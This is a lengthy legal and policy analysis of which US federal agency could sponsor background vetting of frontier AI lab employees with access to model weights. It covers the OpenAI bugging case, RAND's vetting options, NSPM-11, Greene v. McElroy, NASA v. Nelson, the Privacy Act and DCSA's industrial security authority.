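# Which US agency could sponsor security vetting of frontier AI lab staff

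## What it means for an agency to sponsor vetting

Security vetting is the checking of a person's history, contacts and finances to judge whether that person can hold a position of trust. The US federal government vets its own employees and the employees of companies that handle its secrets. It does not ordinarily vet people who work only with a private company's own secrets, and that group includes most staff at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's most valuable secret is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and foreign states want them. But if an engineer works with the weights every day and never sees a classified document, no federal agency has a routine reason to look into that engineer's background.

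To close the gap, an agency would have to sponsor the vetting by stating a government need for the person to be vetted, submitting the case and taking responsibility for the programme. The existing candidates are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce, the intelligence agencies, and Homeland Security together with the FBI. Congress could also create a new body to act as sponsor.

### Why labs want help

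The labs already have their own security measures. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises what the Financial Times found in November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff, and told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting and monitors for insider risk. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter.

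A former intelligence officer who joins a company cannot bring along the government's files. The company can check references, court records and degrees, but it cannot learn on its own whether an applicant appears in intelligence reporting on a foreign service. False identities make this worse, because the company may be checking the records of someone who does not exist. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026, wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Hiring checks also cannot catch pressure put on employees after they join, which Anthropic warned could come from state-backed actors and competitors.

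The subject came into the news on October 13, 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom OpenAI had employed as an engineer since July 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on September 30, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. Its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, though he had no authority to enter it or to join the meetings there. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, not with espionage.

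Whether any foreign government was involved is disputed. On November 24 a magistrate judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond because there was insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's court reporting, quotes a motion in which the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was assuming without support that the investigation was over. In December they asked a judge to order him back into custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

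The case is a weaker argument for government vetting than it looks. If the allegation is true but no foreign intelligence service was involved, a search for links to one would have turned up nothing. OpenAI found the device without any agency's help. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' conclusion that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach. A lab can impose those controls by itself. The case does show a limit of the existing system, though, because the accused is a foreign citizen and the government does not ordinarily give foreign citizens security clearances. The usual route would have been unavailable even if OpenAI had asked for it.

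### How vetting ordinarily runs

Suppose a lab wins a contract to adapt a model for a classified military network. This is a classified contract, meaning one that nobody can perform without access to classified information. An engineer on the project therefore needs a security clearance, which is a government decision that a person is eligible for such access. The engineer cannot apply alone, and the lab cannot request clearances for whomever it likes. The agency that awarded the contract is the sponsor, because its need for the work justifies investigating the engineer.

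The lab's security officer opens the case, and the engineer fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. The engineer also signs releases that let investigators collect records from employers, banks and others. Investigators rely heavily on this consent because much of the material is private, but it does not give an agency a legal mission to investigate.

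Next, the investigating agency compares the engineer's answers with police, court and credit records. For the higher levels of clearance, its investigators also interview the engineer and people who know the engineer. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, does this work for most of the federal government.

An adjudicator then decides, against written criteria, whether the findings make the person an acceptable risk. If the engineer has a debt or a brother abroad, the adjudicator asks whether it could give somebody a hold over the engineer, how serious it is, and whether the engineer was open about it. Neither is disqualifying by itself. If the decision is favourable, the engineer enters continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial, terrorism and other records continue after the first investigation. If it is unfavourable,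 the engineer ordinarily receives written reasons and can answer them and appeal.

One agency need not do all of this. DCSA investigates people for many agencies that make the final decision themselves. For employees of defense contractors, DCSA also adjudicates, but the need for the work still comes from the agency that awarded the contract. The Commerce Department, for example, might borrow investigators to vet lab staff. Whether it could sponsor the vetting depends on whether it can state a need that the law recognises and whether it would answer for the result if a case went wrong.

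The chain normally starts with a classified contract because the contract establishes why the government needs a particular person vetted and obliges the company to respect the outcome. The contract also covers information that belongs to the government, which withholds it from any engineer who fails adjudication.

The engineer may have a colleague who trains the lab's next commercial model and has no part in the military project. That colleague may well be the more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. But the lab owns the weights, so the government has no secret to withhold from the colleague. If the government judged the colleague a bad risk, nothing would happen unless the lab chose to act or a law required it to. Any scheme for vetting lab staff therefore needs a substitute for what the contract supplied.

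### Three forms of help

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes three forms that government help could take. They differ in how much the government examines, who makes the decision, and how much the lab learns.

The most demanding option is a full clearance for lab employees in sensitive roles whose work the government deems to be of national interest, even without a federal contract. DCSA would conduct the whole background check, decide who was eligible, grant them a clearance and enrol them in continuous vetting. Only US citizens, including naturalised ones, could take part. Excluding permanent residents and visa holders would leave a large gap in a frontier lab's vetting. Mitch and colleagues themselves warn that a clearance requirement could shut out part of the highly skilled foreign-born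 workforce on which AI research relies, and slow the research down.

Mitch and colleagues also do not discuss that a clearance determines whether a person may see classified information, while the lab wants to know whether that person should handle the weights. If the government refused a clearance, the lab would still have to choose what to do. If the lab made a clearance a condition of the job, the government would in effect be making hiring decisions about work it does not own. Mitch and colleagues write that the government "may extend" its existing clearance processes to such people, but they cite no statute for doing so.

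A tailored investigation uses selected parts of the clearance investigation, such as a check for association with foreign intelligence agencies, and grants no clearance. The government would assess the risk and share its findings, and the lab would decide whether to hire the person or restrict their access. Because nobody receives a clearance, the citizenship rule need not apply, and Mitch and colleagues think the government may be able to vet foreign nationals this way. A tailored investigation fits the labs' problem better than a clearance does. However, it is also the form for which they explicitly say DCSA would need new authorities, programmes and procedures before it could start.

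Sharing the findings could be hard because the most useful ones would often come from intelligence reporting, and the lab's personnel office may have nobody whom the agency can lawfully tell. If the agency gave only a vague warning without its source, the lab would have to make a serious decision about someone's career with very little information.

Pass-fail screening avoids that difficulty by telling the lab almost nothing. The lab submits the names of people seeking sensitive roles, an agency checks them against security databases for ties to foreign intelligence agencies, terrorism or serious crime, and the lab receives a pass or fail for each category. The agency decides what counts as a fail. Mitch and colleagues do not specify what the lab must do with the results, so in a voluntary scheme the lab would presumably still decide who gets the job. They suggest that Homeland Security,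 the Justice Department or a newly designated AI security body run the screening. They do not say whether it could cover non-citizens. A name check does not inherently depend on citizenship, but a database built mostly from American records will hold little about someone who arrived last year, so a pass would mean little for that person.

This kind of screening has precedents outside classified work. Port workers go through identity, criminal and terrorism checks to get a federal credential, and chemical plants once had to screen their staff against the government's terrorist database. Mitch and colleagues report that the chemical programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to plants. They do not say how many people it screened or how many of the suspicions proved correct, so the figure shows that screening can find suspects but not how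 well it works. Terrorists are also easier to screen for than spies, because a competent intelligence service will try to send someone who is not on any watchlist.

All three forms share some drawbacks. DCSA already had a substantial backlog of investigations when Mitch and colleagues wrote. Databases contain outdated and incomplete entries, and an innocent applicant can lose a job because of a false match. Pass-fail screening may make it especially hard for applicants to learn what went wrong, since the employer does not know either. Employment law limits what a lab can do with the results. California, where several of the labs are based, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. Checks designed to find spies and terrorists can also miss employees who are careless or just want money.

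In the RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compare four broad approaches to securing frontier AI, ranging from a regulator with legal force to voluntary collaboration between government and industry. Help with vetting falls under voluntary collaboration, which they rate lowest of the four for both the security it achieves and the likelihood that companies comply. They reason that it protects only selected areas, and only at firms that choose to take part. A lab with lax security could decline, and its weights might be nearly as useful to a foreign state as those of a lab that took part.

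### What NSPM-11 asks of four officials

The idea gained official standing on June 5, 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security. In section 4(c), he directs four officials to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI technologies. They are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence (who oversees the intelligence agencies), and the Director of the National Security Agency, acting through the agency's AI Security Center. All four are to consult the president's science and technology adviser.

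The only text on vetting in section 4(c) is the phrase "assisting with personnel vetting", one of six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include". The others are sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, joint security research, better protection for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. The four officials "shall" develop partnerships, but including vetting is optional, so they could comply fully with the section without helping to vet anyone. The one threat that the section singles out is malicious distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which can be done without an insider.

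The word "willing" means that the labs also have a choice. The law firm alert Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) accordingly describes the effort as voluntary. A lab that sells to the Pentagon may be less free to refuse, because Section 3 of the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Refusing help with vetting is not listed as an offence, but such a lab might still prefer not to seem unwilling. The word "assisting" suggests that the lab runs its own vetting with government help, which is closer to a tailored investigation or a pass-fail check than to a clearance.

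No Commerce Department official is among the four named in section 4(c), and the Secretary of Commerce is not among the fifteen officials to whom the president addressed the memorandum. The Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FBI director are addressees but have no role in section 4(c), although Mitch and colleagues had proposed Justice and Homeland Security as possible homes for pass-fail screening. These omissions do not forbid the agencies to act, but a Commerce official who wanted to sponsor vetting could not cite section 4(c) as an instruction to do so. The president also did not choose a leader among the four named officials. Agencies are to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", whereas the RAND study had recommended a single lead liaison for the labs.

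The officials' 120 days ran out on October 3, 2026. An agency and a lab could have an agreement on vetting without any public notice, because section 4(c) does not require anyone to announce a partnership, name the companies or report what kinds of help it covers. By contrast, agency heads who grant a waiver from the memorandum's contract-termination rule must report it in writing within 30 days. The president also ordered a classified annex for sensitive matters.

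One of the four has since become more prominent in AI policy. By October 4 the president had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. When the OpenAI arrest became public nine days later, Clayton said in the Department of Justice announcement that the intelligence agencies remained committed to protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats. His statement shows interest in the problem but does not offer to sponsor background checks.

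Section 7 of the White House memorandum limits what any of the four agencies could do with it. Agencies must carry out the memorandum "consistent with applicable law", and their legal authority stays the same. The memorandum is subject to the availability of appropriations, so it provides no money for investigators. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab could not sue for help it had been promised under section 4(c), and an employee who failed a check could not rely on the memorandum to challenge the result. The president has told agencies to use the powers they have, but he has added no statutory power to investigate a private employee who holds no classified contract. An agency that wants to do that will need authority from another source.

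## The legal powers a sponsor needs

A federal agency needs legal powers to open a file on someone, even if a company asks it to. A hypothetical case shows which powers it needs. Ruth and Tomas are engineers who train commercial models at the same frontier lab. Both can copy the model weights, and neither works on a classified contract or has applied for a government job. Ruth is a US citizen, and Tomas is a Czech citizen with a green card, which makes him a lawful permanent resident. The lab wants the government's help in checking both of them, and both are willing to sign the forms.

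An agency that wanted to sponsor their vetting would need four things:

1. A mission that covers them. A statute or presidential order must make it part of the agency's work to vet people in their position.
2. Lawful access to the records. The agency must be able to obtain police, court and government files about them, and to pass on whatever the lab is supposed to learn.
3. Money that it may spend on the task. Congress must have provided funds for a purpose that includes this work.
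4. A legal consequence, if the result is to bind anyone. A contract, regulation or statute must oblige the lab to act on an unfavourable result. A purely advisory scheme can do without this.

These four requirements come from different bodies of law, and no court has set them out as a single test. An agency can easily meet one and fail another.

Signed consent helps mainly with access to records. It lets investigators see private files, as in a clearance case, and lets an agency disclose a file it would otherwise have to withhold. It does not give the sponsor a mission or funding. Nor does Ruth's consent to an investigation oblige the lab to move her off a project if the investigation goes badly.

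The mission is rarely in dispute in ordinary vetting, because the person works for the government or wants to. The government-wide *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued jointly by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management, cover people who work "for or on behalf of" the federal government. Each person must have a primary affiliated agency, which is responsible for enrolling them in continuous vetting. Once the person neither works for the government nor seeks to, the agency must end the continuous vetting and any investigation in progress.

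Those standards mention "private sector personnel", but only those already subject to vetting by the executive branch. An official could not use that phrase to include Ruth and Tomas, who have no affiliated agency and are not seeking federal work. If an agency enrolled them anyway, the rule for ending an investigation would seem to apply on the first day.

### Greene v. McElroy

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) most clearly shows the danger of acting on a vague mission. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, joined the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO) in 1937 and rose to general manager. ERCO made equipment for the armed forces, and Greene received three clearances in 1949 and 1950. In a security agreement for a classified Navy project, the company had promised to exclude from its military work anyone the military named in writing.

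A military board revoked Greene's clearances in December 1951. He appealed, and after a hearing in January 1952 a second board let him return to secret work. In April 1953, the Secretary of the Navy reviewed the case without a hearing and asked ERCO to exclude Greene from its Navy projects. The agreement did not require ERCO to dismiss him, but the company had no work left that he could do as general manager, so it discharged him. His salary fell from $18,000 a year to $4,400, which he earned as a draftsman at an architectural firm.

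Greene got another hearing a year after he lost his job. The allegations covered 1942 to 1947 and included friendships with Communists, contacts with Soviet embassy officials, and a dinner that several Supreme Court justices had also attended. Greene answered that the friends were his former wife's, and ERCO executives testified that he had met the officials to win business for the company. The board ruled against him, relying on investigators' reports of what informants had said. Greene could not read the reports or question the informants, and the board members had never met the informants.

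The Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Warren, held only that, "in the absence of explicit authorization from either the President or Congress", the officials had no power to deprive Greene of his job in a proceeding where he could not confront and cross-examine the people whose statements were used against him. It did not decide whether such a procedure was constitutional, or whether the president could authorise it alone or Congress would have to act.

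The Court accepted that the Defense Department had authority to run a clearance programme that included confrontation and cross-examination, even though Congress had never specifically created one, so the ruling does not bar vetting in private industry. The Court was willing to infer authority from general standards and long acquiescence where the government is clearly free to act, but not for a procedure that might be unconstitutional and could end someone's career.

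The Court rejected every source of authority the government's lawyers offered. Two presidents had issued executive orders requiring agencies to control the spread of classified information, but neither had addressed how an employee could contest the evidence. The statutes that created the Defense Department and governed its purchasing were no more specific. Congress had also appropriated money to repay workers who lost wages while their clearances were wrongly suspended. The Court did not count that as approval of the hearings, because the repayments had nothing to do with how the boards ran them. An agency with a budget line for vetting therefore cannot assume that Congress has approved the way it vets. President Eisenhower authorised hearing procedures in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, but only for access to classified information.

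A programme built on NSPM-11 would have a presidential document that mentions personnel vetting, which the programme in Greene lacked. It should not matter that this document is not labelled an executive order. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that a directive has the same substantive legal effect as an executive order, and that this effect depends on the substance of the president's action.

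The White House memorandum is inadequate in substance because the president does not describe a vetting procedure in it, let alone approve one in which Tomas could lose his job over an intelligence report he is not allowed to see. Yet an agency will rarely let an employee cross-examine its intelligence sources. If it used their reports to force Tomas out with only the memorandum as its authority, it would repeat the Defense Department's mistake.

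*Greene* is much less of an obstacle if the lab is free to ignore the agency's advice. ERCO had no choice but to comply with the Navy's request. If an agency warns the lab about Tomas and the lab decides for itself to move him, the government can argue that it deprived him of nothing. That argument is weaker if the lab's federal business depends on following the warning. *Greene* does not establish when advice becomes a deprivation, so an agency relying on NSPM-11 alone would be safer keeping its findings clearly advisory, which means no one would have to follow them.

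Justice Clark, the only dissenter, found the case simple because nobody has a constitutional right to see the government's military secrets. This is a serious argument about clearances, over which the Court later gave agencies wide latitude in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). But it would not help the government much against Ruth or Tomas, because the weights are the lab's secret and the lab has already chosen to trust both of them with it.

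The place of work matters too. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a commanding officer's decision to bar Rachel Brawner, a cook, from a naval gun factory. In the same opinion, the Court described Greene as an engineer employed by a private contractor "on private property". Ruth and Tomas work in an office that belongs to the lab, so their situation is closer to Greene's than to Brawner's.

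### NASA v. Nelson

The 28 employees in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011) objected at an earlier stage than Greene, to the questions the government was asking rather than to the loss of a job. They worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which NASA owns and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs under a government contract. All held jobs that the government classed as non-sensitive. Many had been there for decades, and none had ever gone through a government background investigation.

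In 2004 the president ordered common identification standards for federal employees and contractors. To carry out the order, NASA changed its contract with Caltech, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in January 2007. The laboratory told staff to complete a background check by October or lose access to the site and face dismissal by Caltech.

The check was modest compared with a clearance investigation. Employees filled in a form about their addresses, education, jobs and any illegal drug use in the past year, and signed a release. The government ran their details through FBI and other federal databases and sent short questionnaires to employers, schools, landlords and references. The employees objected to a question about treatment or counselling for recent drug use, and to open-ended questions in which references could report adverse information about a person's finances, mental stability,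 general behaviour or "other matters". A federal appeals court found both likely to be unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some interest in keeping personal matters private. It held that, whatever that interest covers, the government may ask reasonable questions of this sort in an employment background investigation covered by the Privacy Act, the federal law that restricts what agencies do with personal records. The government did not have to show that each question was necessary or the least intrusive way to get the information. All eight justices who took part agreed on the outcome, though Justices Scalia and Thomas would have said that no such constitutional right exists.

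Although the people who lost worked for Caltech, the ruling is not a broad permission to vet private employees. The Court put great weight on the fact that NASA was acting "as proprietor" and manager of its own operations, a role in which the government has much more freedom than when it regulates the public. The employees argued that contractors should be treated differently from civil servants, but the Court disagreed because their duties matched those of NASA's civil servants, their work was critical to NASA's mission, and taxpayers had put billions of dollars into it. The employees also wanted continued access to a federal site.

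None of that is true of Ruth and Tomas. Their lab owns or rents the building, and a private company pays for the work and owns the product. If an agency ordered them to fill in the same form, it would be regulating them, not managing its own staff. It might still win in court, because the justices in NASA's case relied partly on *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), which let New York, acting as a regulator, collect the names of patients prescribed certain dangerous drugs. Congress could probably require some vetting at frontier labs if it also protected the information, but the government would have to justify that requirement as regulation and could not rely on NASA's victory alone.

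The privacy objection mostly doesn't apply to a voluntary scheme, because Ruth and Tomas could refuse to take part. They would be less free to refuse if the lab made consent a condition of the job, but the NASA contractors faced the same pressure and still lost their privacy case.

The Court ruled on privacy, not on whether NASA had authority to run the checks, and it did not consider the criteria for rejecting someone. The decision therefore supports an agency that asks reasonable questions, but it does not settle what the agency may do with the answers. NASA could insist on the check at the laboratory because it had written the check into its contract with Caltech.

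### Getting the records

An agency that has found a mission covering Ruth will want to know whether the police have ever arrested her, and state and local authorities hold many arrest records. Under section 9101 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Access to criminal history records for national security and other purposes*, courts and police agencies must give a covered agency the full criminal history of the person under investigation when it asks. State law cannot prevent this. The history must include sealed records if state and local police can use them for background checks.

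The covered agencies include the Departments of Defense, State, Transportation and Homeland Security, the CIA, the FBI, the Office of Personnel Management and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Departments of Energy and Commerce are not named, but either could qualify if a federal statute authorised it to conduct background investigations, or if the officials who oversee federal vetting delegated that power to it. A contractor investigating on behalf of a covered agency also qualifies, but a screening firm that works only for the lab does not.

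Being a covered agency is not enough, because Congress also listed the purposes for which an agency may ask. They are:

- deciding whether someone may have access to classified information;
- deciding whether someone may hold sensitive national security duties or positions;
- accepting or keeping someone in the armed forces;
- filling positions of public trust in the government or on a government contract;
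- assessing the basic suitability or fitness of federal and contractor employees;
- issuing credentials under the 2004 order that led to the NASA case;
- running certain checks for the Federal Aviation Administration.

The list does not include protecting a private company's trade secrets. An agency's lawyer would have the best argument under the item on sensitive national security duties. The item on positions of public trust covers only people who work for the government or on a government contract, but Congress attached no such condition to sensitive duties. The lawyer could therefore argue that Ruth's daily access to weights that foreign states want is a sensitive national security duty, whoever employs her.

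An agency could make this argument, but it is not strong. These requests must follow the federal investigative standards, which are part of a vetting system built around government work. Almost every other item on the list also concerns government personnel or government information. A cautious police records office might refuse the request, so an agency would be unwise to base a whole programme on winning that dispute.

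An agency needs Ruth's written consent before it can obtain the records, and she must consent to their release for the purposes that Congress listed. If she signs a form that gives some other purpose, that does not enlarge the agency's powers under section 9101. Once an agency has properly obtained the records, it may also use them for other national security or criminal justice purposes "authorized by law". That clause covers only the use of records the agency already has, and the agency would still have to identify the law that authorised the new use.

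Section 9101 has no citizenship test, so an agency with a proper purpose could ask about Tomas just as it could about Ruth. It would learn little about his life before graduate school, though. Congress directed the State Department's office for Americans overseas to share what it holds about a person's dealings with foreign police or intelligence agencies, but that office exists mainly to help US citizens abroad. It is therefore more likely to have a file on Ruth's arrest during a holiday in Prague than on anything Tomas did when he lived there.

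Section 9101 also gives no access to intelligence reporting, because it covers only criminal histories. Other laws let the FBI check fingerprints for some private employers, but a fingerprint check will not reveal a relationship with a foreign intelligence officer unless that relationship led to an arrest or another entry in the files.

### What an agency may keep and what it may tell the lab

The Privacy Act (5 U.S.C. § 552a) governs how an agency handles the information once it has it. The Act protects US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so Ruth and Tomas have the same rights under it, but a colleague on a temporary work visa would not have those rights.

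An agency's mission also limits the information it may keep about a person. The information must be relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or executive order requires the agency to accomplish. An official who relied on NSPM-11 would have trouble showing that such a requirement exists. Even if a presidential memorandum counts as an executive order for this purpose, the president made help with vetting optional. The official could reply that the partnerships themselves are mandatory and that vetting is one way to carry them out. That reply is reasonable, but a court might not accept it as grounds for keeping a file on Ruth's debts and foreign friends.

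An agency must state its legal authority before it can collect personal information from lab employees. Any form that asks for this information must say which statute or executive order authorises the request, whether the employee has to answer, how the agency will use the information, and what happens if the employee refuses.

The lab will want to know the result, but under the Privacy Act an agency generally may not disclose a record from its filing systems to anyone outside the agency without the written consent of the person it concerns. The Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) counted twelve exceptions, and the Act's current text has thirteen, including one for the Congressional Budget Office. None specifically covers telling a private employer the results of vetting its staff.

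The closest exception is for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that set up a vetting programme for labs could name disclosure to the employer as a routine use, but it would have to publish the new use in the Federal Register and give the public at least 30 days to comment. This works best for records the agency collects for the programme. If another agency had gathered a report on Tomas years earlier to decide his immigration status, its lawyers would have to consider whether disclosing it to a private employer was compatible with that purpose.

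Written consent is simpler. Ruth and Tomas could each sign a form letting the agency report its findings to a named security officer at the lab. Unless the agency had published a suitable routine use, they would need to sign even for pass-fail screening, because a "fail" result is itself information about the person screened. But neither of them can consent for a brother or a former roommate whose own file contains the important fact. Consent also does not declassify anything, so the agency might still have to withhold a finding that came from a secret source.

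Caltech, which employed the NASA contractors, learned very little from their vetting. Designated laboratory employees checked that the forms were complete, but the government did not give Caltech the adverse information it found. This made sense because NASA controlled access to the site and could act on the information itself. A frontier lab controls its own weights, so someone has to tell it enough to decide who gets access to them.

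The Privacy Act also gives employees some protection against mistakes. Before an agency sends a record to a private company, it must make reasonable efforts to ensure the record is accurate, complete and up to date. Ruth can generally ask to see her file and request corrections. The agency may not keep a record of how she exercises her First Amendment rights, such as which protests she attends, unless she or a statute expressly authorises it, or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. No such statute restricted the officials who looked into Greene's bookshop membership and his copies of the *Daily Worker* in the 1950s.

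### Paying another agency to investigate

Few of the possible sponsors have enough investigators of their own, but a sponsor can hire another agency's under the Economy Act (31 U.S.C. § 1535). The sponsor may place an order if it has money available and decides that the order is in the government's best interest, and if the other agency can do the work and a private company could not do it as conveniently or cheaply. The sponsor then pays the actual cost.

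The Economy Act lets an agency buy help with its own work, but it does not expand the agency's responsibilities. An agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. If the Commerce Department has no funds it could lawfully spend on vetting Ruth itself, it cannot pay DCSA to vet her. Paying DCSA would not give Commerce DCSA's powers either. DCSA is a covered agency under section 9101 because it is part of the Defense Department, but it could demand Ruth's police records only for one of the purposes listed there.

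To run a vetting service on fees from the labs, a sponsor would need a statute that allowed it to charge the fees and keep them. Federal officials who receive money from a private source must ordinarily deposit it in the Treasury and cannot spend it without an appropriation. The labs could not pay through the Economy Act, because only federal agencies can place orders under it.

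## The Defense Department and its security agency

The Defense Department looks like the natural sponsor because its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) already does most of the government's vetting. DCSA is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions and completed more than 2.6 million background investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to its fact sheet for that year, *Personnel Vetting*. But it would need a legal reason to investigate Ruth and Tomas, who train commercial models and hold no classified contract, and almost all of its legal reasons involve classified information.

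### Where DCSA gets its authority

DCSA became the government's main investigator in 2019, when the Office of Personnel Management transferred its investigations bureau to the Pentagon, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. Section 925 of the defense authorization act for 2018 had already given the department authority to investigate its own personnel, and President Trump moved the rest of the bureau's work in Executive Order 13869. Both measures determined which agency investigates, without expanding whom the government may investigate.

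The department's authority over private companies is older, dating from January 1993, when President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program to protect classified information that agencies release to companies. According to the National Archives' *Executive Order 12829* (1993), the Secretary of Defense inspects those companies and decides which of their employees are eligible for access, both for his own department and for other agencies. The order covers current and prospective contractors, licensees and grantees, so it applies to a lab that is bidding for classified work but not to one that has never sought it.

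The Secretary of Defense may perform industrial security functions for other agencies at their request, under a statute that OpenJurist's *Defense industrial security* reproduces. Those functions concern classified information held by contractors. The Commerce Department could therefore ask DCSA to clear the staff of a company doing classified work for Commerce, but this statute would not let it have DCSA investigate Ruth.

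Executive Order 12968, from 1995, also limits clearances across the executive branch. Officials may request or grant eligibility only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access", except at agencies that require all their employees to hold a clearance. The wording is quoted in *Can You Get a Security Clearance Without a Job Offer?*, an article on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net. Ruth's job requires access to the weights but not to anything classified.

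Executive Order 10865, which President Eisenhower issued after *Greene v. McElroy*, sets the procedure for denying a contractor's employee access to classified information. The employee can demand written reasons, answer them, appear in person with a lawyer and cross-examine hostile witnesses, with exceptions that mainly protect confidential intelligence sources. The standard still favours the government. Under *EO 10865 Amended* (1960), an official may grant access only on finding it "clearly consistent with the national interest", so an employee whose case leaves real doubt is denied access.

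These hearings would not be available to everyone DCSA might investigate. When President Bush created the industrial programme, he amended Eisenhower's order so that its sections on granting and revoking access apply to access "pursuant to Executive Order No. 12829". If DCSA investigated Ruth outside that programme and advised her lab to keep her away from the weights, she would have no right to a hearing under Eisenhower's order. The department would have to create a procedure for her and risk losing in court, as it did against Greene.

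### Where a lab without a classified contract drops out

Suppose Ruth's lab has no classified contract and asks DCSA to clear the 200 employees who can copy its weights. The request would have to follow the industrial security rule, part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The July 2026 text of eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets out the following steps.

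1. **A sponsor for the company.** Before DCSA can clear an employee for access, the company needs a facility clearance, a decision that the company itself may have access to classified information. A company cannot apply for its own. A government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it.
2. **A need for access.** The company must need classified information in connection with a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one. Wanting to protect its own secrets does not count.
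3. **An acceptable company.** It must be organised and located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and be free of foreign control to a degree that DCSA can accept. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme must all hold clearances.
4. **A need for each employee.** The company must determine that access is essential to an employee's work on a classified contract. It must keep its requests to the minimum number, and it may not use them to build up a "cache of cleared employees".

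The lab fails at the first step because no agency has a reason to sponsor it. A friendly official's signature on the form would not be enough, because the lab would also fail at the second step. Even with a facility clearance, the lab could not request clearances for 200 engineers who will never open a classified document, because the fourth step forbids it.

The ban on self-sponsorship makes sense because the secrets belong to the government, and a government office should have to confirm that a company needs them. Without that check, companies would have a strong incentive to collect clearances as a credential, at public expense. The rule also forbids companies from using their facility clearances in advertising.

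The lab's weights also don't qualify for the same treatment as government secrets, even if they would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The rule defines "classified information" as information that the government has formally determined to need protection under the classification order or the Atomic Energy Act. A lower category, controlled unclassified information, excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems unless it came from the government or the company created it for the government. The weights of a commercial model fall outside both categories.

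Section 117.2(b)(1) of the rule offers one way around the programme, because it leaves agencies free to grant access to any individual they designate. The Secretary of Defense could use it to clear a lab's head of security for briefings on foreign spies. In RAND's study, Mitch and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to give clearances to vetted lab personnel so that the government can share intelligence with them. But the 1995 order still requires a need for access. The head of security would read the intelligence, but it is hard to argue that 200 researchers would, and a briefing arranged just to justify investigating them would be a pretext.

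### Would DCSA need new authority?

Mitch and colleagues do not name the laws that prevent tailored investigations, but the statutes support their view that DCSA would need new authorities.

The department's best argument that it already has authority is section 1564 of title 10. The section lets the Secretary create a process to speed up investigations for department and contractor personnel "engaged in sensitive duties that are critical to the national security", as reproduced in November 2026 by CustomsMobile's *Security clearance investigations*. Under subsection (f), as reproduced in FindLaw's *Security clearance investigations*, such duties can be sensitive without involving anything classified. A department lawyer might read these provisions together and conclude that Congress wanted the Pentagon to vet people like Ruth.

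The rest of the sentence contradicts that reading. The Secretary may speed up only investigations "necessary for granting security clearances", and a tailored investigation does not lead to a clearance. The section covers private employees only if they work for Defense Department contractors, so it does not apply to a lab with no contract. Its funding provision only lets the Secretary pay to investigate certain applicants for department jobs, including people leaving the armed forces because of a disability. Elsewhere in the U.S. Code, Congress defined a "personnel security investigation" as one required to determine whether someone is eligible for access to classified information.

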